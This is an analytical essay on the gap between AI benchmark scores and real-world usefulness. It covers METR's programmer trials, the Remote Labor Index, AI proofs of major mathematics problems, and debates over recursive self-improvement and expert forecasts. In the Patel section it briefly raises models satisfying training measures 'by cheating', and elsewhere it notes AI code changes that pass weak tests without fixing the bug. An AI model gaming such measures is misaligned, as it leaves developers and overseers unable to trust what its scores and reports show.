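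Success on one kind of coding doesn't guarantee success on another, even though a general factor accounts for much of the variation between models. Kimi K3.1 beats Cognition's SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, by 59.7% to 50.0%, but trails it on FrontierCode 2.0, by 19.9% to 41.3%. Cognition argues that tasks in benchmarks like Terminal-Bench specify exactly what to build, while FrontierCode requires the model to infer what the user would want. That could explain the reversal, but Cognition also designed FrontierCode and may have trained its model with the same standards in mind.

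### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

None of these benchmarks measures how much time AI saves a programmer. METR measured this in early 2025, partly because faster programming could speed up AI research. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, popular open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes and new features, which averaged about two hours each. Before starting, they estimated how long each task would take with and without AI.

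The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task, so that developers couldn't save AI for the tasks that suited it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, with the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers recorded their screens, reported how long they worked, and received $150 an hour. Economists and machine-learning experts also forecast the result.

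| | Effect of AI on working time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers estimated after finishing.

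The developers' mistake is more surprising than the experts'. The experts had to infer the result from evidence such as benchmark scores and earlier studies of simpler programming tasks. The developers had used the tools on their own code for weeks, yet their estimate moved only four points toward the truth. One reason may be that each developer did each task only once, so someone who spent two hours on a bug with AI never found out how long it would have taken without it.

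### How a capable tool can slow people down

The merge study makes the slowdown easier to understand. Suppose a developer would need T minutes to do a task alone, and needs c minutes to explain it to the AI, wait, and check the result. The AI produces an acceptable change with probability p. If it fails, the developer does the task alone after all. The average time is then

c + (1 − p) × T

and the AI saves time only if p is greater than c ÷ T. For an hour-long task with 25 minutes of explaining, waiting and checking, the break-even success rate is 42%. If the AI succeeds half the time, the task takes 55 minutes on average. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the task takes 67 minutes, longer than without AI.

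According to METR, the best models of early 2025 solved 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would have accepted a little over half of those solutions, as in the merge study, the real success rate was below 30%. In this example, anyone who relied on the test results would have expected to save a little time but would have lost time instead. The minutes in the example are invented, and developers in the trial could choose not to use AI on tasks where it seemed useless. They also knew their projects extremely well, which kept T low, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

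The same formula shows why the result went out of date so quickly. At an 80% success rate, the hour-long task takes 37 minutes.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and reported on it in February 2026. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

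The true savings were probably larger. Many developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR was now paying $50 an hour instead of $150. Of those who did take part, 30–50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

Researchers can miss a large time saving from AI if developers keep some tasks out of a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten would save 20% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

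Some developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were only weak evidence of the size of the change, and it began redesigning the experiment. Models have improved greatly since then. People who still cite the 19% slowdown as the effect of AI on programmers are making the opposite mistake to those who generalize from headline achievements, because they are judging current tools by an early failure.

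### Asking AI what 27 + 56 is

People who aren't programmers also overestimate how much time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 participants and 24 simple tasks that each take a person less than five minutes. The easiest included naming one Olympic medalist and adding 27 and 56.

In the second experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, either alone or with a chatbot:

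| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Participants were nearly right about how long the tasks take without AI, but with AI the tasks took twice as long as they expected. Even the 7.5-second difference could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

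Participants seem to have overlooked the work of using the chatbot. They weren't mistaken about what AI can do, since any current chatbot can add two numbers. They spent an average of 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds dealing with the answer, even though 41% of the prompts were copies of the instructions. On the easy tasks, c was greater than T in the formula, so even a chatbot that is always right would have slowed them down.

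When Yu and colleagues asked about help from another participant instead, people predicted that it would save only about 11 seconds.

A slow tool can still be worth using if it makes work less tiring, and participants in this experiment did find the tasks somewhat easier with AI. But they overestimated that benefit too, predicting that effort would fall by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale when it fell by 0.62.

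### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete projects that clients have paid freelancers to do, such as building a web application, analyzing data, designing a building or animating a video. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project.

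The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. This definition comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organizations that created the index.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights the gain on the index by Anthropic's November model as large and important.

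Fable 5 also scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Its result on the freelance projects is so different largely because many of them require drawing, modelling or video rather than programming. The projects are also much longer than a typical bug fix, and clients expect a finished product. It would have been a serious mistake to infer from the 95% that the model could replace most freelancers. The 2.5% was no reason for freelancers to feel secure either, because that figure rose more than sixfold in nine months.

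An AI agent with a low automation rate can also be useful. If explaining a 25-hour project to the agent and checking the result takes one hour, the agent saves time on average as long as it succeeds more than 4% of the time. At a success rate of 16.1%, it would save about three hours per project. This assumes that the agent does as well on long projects as on short ones, which is unlikely, and that the freelancer can tell which results are good enough. However, the index does not count the value of rejected drafts, which might still save a professional several hours.

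### Ability, scoring and self-assessment

In the merge study, the scoring rule accounted for about 25 problems in every 100 of the gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness. The models passed the tests on 58, but their work met the maintainers' adjusted standard on 33. They failed the tests on the other 42, mostly through lack of ability, although flawed tests account for some of these failures. Some of the 25 also reflect a lack of ability, because some changes passed weak tests without fixing the bug. Changes with clumsy style may have needed only a better prompt or one round of comments.

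The freelance index doesn't have this gap, because people judge the finished work. Its low scores mainly reflect what the agents couldn't yet do, and the scores are rising quickly.

Developers thought they had saved 20% of their time when they had lost 19%. This 39-point gap was an error of self-assessment, which neither ability nor scoring can explain. A better benchmark wouldn't have corrected it, because the developers already had better evidence than any benchmark could give them.

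Experience with AI may even make this kind of error worse. In their third experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to think they would have been faster alone. An employer who wants to know whether AI saves time therefore needs to measure it rather than rely on the estimates of frequent users, which may be less accurate than other people's.

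## Mathematical results of 2025 and 2026 and forecasts for other fields

Mathematics has produced some of the most striking headline AI results of the past two years, and experts disagree about how much these results show about other kinds of work. A computer can check every step of a proof, so an AI system's proof that passes the check settles the question, whereas a computer program can pass its tests and still have faults.

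### Sixteen months of results

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. That month Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 5%. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

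AI was also solving problems that nobody had solved before. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) describes how quickly the results arrived in 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these in 2000. OpenAI released 377 more results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

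The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a statement about a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

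Volunteers checked the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs confirmed that the proof is valid. On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. That draft had not been formally verified, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

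The Riemann proof is a best result, though, and took an expert months of repeated work with Claude, so an amateur can't judge from it what to expect from one request. The 377 results are better evidence of what a single prompt can do, but how much they show depends on how many problems OpenAI tried. The model solved most of them if OpenAI tried 500, but fewer than one in a hundred if it tried 50,000. Patel's interview with the mathematician Terence Tao has a segment on this kind of selection bias in reported AI discoveries.

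### Patel's argument

The mathematician Kit Yates thinks AI has now overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours" (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Anyone who ranks tasks by how hard people find them might conclude that AI will soon be able to do all the easier ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches an equally broad conclusion through better reasoning.

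Earlier this year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, explains that the speed of progress in mathematics was a very important reason for changing his mind. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Within a few years, AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check.
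2. AI research consists largely of such problems.
3. So AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
4. AI systems doing this research will fit as much progress into one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.
5. Better ways of training AI usually improve its performance on many kinds of task.
6. So by 2030, AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

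In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He says current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and he doesn't argue that a system able to prove theorems must be able to do other jobs. He sees mathematics as an example of what happens to work that can be checked, and AI research as the next example.

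The first step is sound, but Patel exaggerates how fast the change was. He recalls that in 2024 models could solve almost no problems in a high school contest. That was true of ordinary chatbots, but specialized systems from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at that year's Olympiad.

The second step is more doubtful. Patel discusses an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and may care about an obscure conjecture only because it could lead to a new theory, but AI companies are happy with a training method that works, even if nobody knows why.

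This reply seems right about a good deal of AI research, but somebody still has to decide what counts as working. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't satisfy by cheating. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures, and GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score there without being good at working out what users want. So a company could do very well on Patel's measures and still be some way from a system that can do everyone's job.

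Patel also cites more direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Patel's third figure is weaker evidence because it measures the cost of AI use, not how much more researchers discovered. Over one summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of AI use a day to more than $7,000.

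### Erdil's reply

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in his essay on Moravec's paradox that he expected AI to take over mathematics before car repair. In the November 27 discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he mostly doubts the fourth step, which requires a feedback loop, in which better AI finds better ways to build AI, to run for a long time without many more chips or much more real-world data. He puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%.

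A simple model shows what they disagree about. Suppose AI researchers quickly produce improvements worth one year of ordinary progress, and each round of improvements makes possible another round r times as large. The total, in years of ordinary progress, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the loop produces two years of progress before stopping, and if r is 0.9, it produces ten. If r is 1 or more, the loop continues until something else stops it. A chip shortage could keep r low because researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting.

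Proofs of famous theorems provide very little evidence about r, since proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't make Claude better at proving the next theorem. METR's finding is more relevant, but AI companies were adding chips throughout that year, so it doesn't show how long a self-improvement loop would last without more chips.

People can therefore agree on what the mathematical results show and still disagree about 2030. Suppose two people both give a 70% chance to AI matching the best AI researchers by 2029. If one gives the loop a 25% chance of running long enough after that and the other gives it 75%, their overall estimates are about 18% and 53%, close to Erdil's and Kokotajlo's.

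Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, so he isn't predicting a slowdown. His median date for full automation is 2040. In April 2025, he told Patel that human-level AI was three decades away, so his forecast has also moved much earlier, though the two questions differed slightly. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, one of his earlier reasons was that he thought acting independently was a much harder problem for AI than specialized skill.

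### What a perfect checker makes possible

Patel's argument depends on how many other fields resemble mathematics. The most important difference is how reliably answers can be checked. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a correct proof on each try, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 tries, and Lean will reject all the failures.

Now suppose the model works in a field where the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. The 5,000 tries yield about five right answers and 50 wrong ones that pass, so only 9% of the accepted answers are right. For a checker that accepts every right answer,

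share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the chance that a single try is right and f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. When f is zero, the result is 100% however small p is. A mathematician with Lean can therefore get good work from a model that is nearly always wrong, while a lawyer who has to read every draft cannot.

Neuroskeptic (2026), a neuroscientist, argues in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that scientists who work with data can't discard failed approaches as reliably as Claude could, because they can never be completely sure of the data. Claude could try any approach to the proof and build on smaller results that the proof checker Lean had confirmed. Anthropic hasn't published the full logs, but Neuroskeptic thinks the number of failed strategies must have been vast.

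A good checker also makes practice cheap, as automatic scoring did for AlphaZero. And the statement of a theorem contains everything that a solver needs to know about the problem, apart from mathematics itself. Few jobs are like that. These are rough judgments about five kinds of work:

| | Can a computer check the answer? | What does another try cost? | Is everything the AI needs written down? |
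|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem | Yes, completely | Computing time | Yes, or nearly |
| AI research | Often, through measured scores | Computing time, sometimes a great deal | Mostly, inside the company |
| Fixing a software bug | Partly, since tests miss faults | Computing time | Not the project's unwritten conventions |
| Neuroscience | No, it takes an experiment | Weeks or months in a laboratory | No, the data may not exist yet |
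| Advising a patient | No, and the outcome may take years | A real patient's time and safety | No, patients leave things out |

AI research is closer to mathematics than the other three, as Patel says, but its experiments can be expensive. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training. Patel thinks the computing for this one comparison cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000.

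Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly from the mathematical results, because so much of physics is getting the mathematics right. In biology and the social sciences, a missing proof almost never holds up progress.

### Fields where answers are hard to check

Nobody has good evidence on how fast AI is improving at work that is hard to check, partly because such work is hard to score. Correlations between benchmarks can't settle the question, because benchmarks include only tasks that someone has found a way to score.

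The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whether AI improves on work that a computer can't mark, because people judge the freelance projects in it. The best agent's score rose more than sixfold in nine months, which is strong evidence that AI does improve on such work.

The history of training methods also supports Patel's fifth step. Researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, for translation, but it proved just as useful for writing text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them for many kinds of work. It is therefore reasonable to expect some progress in mathematics to carry over to tasks such as planning a project or comparing two contracts, but this history doesn't show that AI will improve as quickly at those tasks as at proofs.

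Even in mathematics, some judgments take so long that nobody can use them for training. Patel's June interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, discusses how it can take a century to find out whether a new mathematical concept was a good one. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should give people understanding, so they deny that a proof nobody can follow is a proof in the full sense. Mathematicians who reject that definition can still agree that Lean checks whether a theorem is true, not whether it was worth proving.

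Medicine also has slow checks, because a new drug must be tested in patients even if AI designs it perfectly. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked its expert panel in *Wave 2* what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from drugs that AI discovered. The median forecast was 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Experts with low forecasts pointed out that approval usually takes more than ten years and that, as far as they knew, no such drug had started the final stage of trials.

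### Forecasts that were far too low

Experts have also made the opposite mistake, and on mathematics they made it repeatedly. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

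| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

When a good forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen, so one such miss proves little. If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But language models improved at many tasks at once, so the results weren't independent, and the participants probably made one large mistake about the pace of AI that affected all four forecasts. They also finished forecasting just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

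The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, but across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Their accuracy also had almost no connection with their views on long-term risks, so the fact that someone correctly predicted in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold may be little extra reason to trust their views about superintelligence in 2030.

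### Would AI help solve a Millennium Prize problem?

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In August and September 2025, shortly after the Olympiad gold, it asked 277 experts when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution about a year later.

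In their written reasons, many of the experts who thought a Millennium problem was likely to be solved cited the Olympiad result and progress on FrontierMath. The doubters said that Millennium problems were a different kind of challenge. One mathematician noted that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known methods, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others thought that Millennium problems needed deep new concepts that current models could not produce.

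The doubters were wrong this time, although their reasoning was sensible and resembles many of the warnings against generalizing too far from a game or an exam. One reason may be that Olympiad problems and Millennium problems, despite their difference in difficulty, both have answers that a computer can check.

In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Many of the optimists also relied on this remark, while the doubters mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. He was wrong about which company would publish first, but his date was off by only a couple of months.

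The 10% figure overstates the error, however, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Many people with low forecasts gave this as a reason why 2027 and 2030 were almost impossible, so they seem to have been predicting when a prize would be awarded as much as what AI could do. The Riemann hypothesis is a clearer example of the error, though a second-hand one. Neuroskeptic recalls that only weeks before the proof, experts were suggesting AI might be ready for it by 2050.

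### How forecasts have moved

Surveys have found large shifts in AI researchers' forecasts after headline results. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers in 2022 and 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which they saw a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and are the obvious explanation, but neither survey tested whether they caused the shift.

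When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 2023 answer was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together. The gap of nearly 70 years suggests that many researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the question's wording, and it makes a shift of 13 years look less impressive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has changed its forecasts less. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026 on how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one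 point of their first answer.

The panel also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation, at a reasonable cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050. Patel expects AI to meet a higher standard 20 years sooner. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had already found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

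Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. The Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the project, after readers found an error in how it had presented one such question.

The panel gave these answers before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, so nobody yet knows how much those results have changed its forecasts. But there was already a sign that the panel was still too cautious. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. Experts predicted that this task length would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the gain expected over eight months had occurred within 18 days.

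### Benchmarks and effects on the world

The experts who underestimated AI's benchmark scores may also have overestimated its effects on the world. Someone who thinks a task requires general intelligence will predict that AI won't manage it for a long time, and will also expect enormous consequences when it does. Hofstadter reasoned this way about chess in 1979. Some of the panel's doubters may have done so about the Millennium problems, which they said required "truly out of the box thinking". After September, they had to conclude either that AI can now think this way and will soon transform other fields, or that the problems hadn't required such thinking.

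There is little evidence that experts make both errors. The tournament's participants overestimated some kinds of technological progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the climate experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So participants who underestimated progress in software also overestimated progress in equipment that somebody has to build, pay for and install. But these forecasts were about climate technology, and experts may not make the same error about the effects of AI.

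Some people who overestimated AI had not earlier been too pessimistic about what it could do. This is true of the machine-learning experts who expected AI to save programmers 38% of their time in METR's first trial, and of Hinton when he gave his 2016 advice about radiologists. The panel's forecasts of drug sales look cautious, if anything.

The tournament collected forecasts of both benchmark scores and economic effects from the same people. These forecasts would settle the matter, but the questions on how many people in rich countries are in the labor force and how much of US output comes from software and information services do not resolve until 2030.
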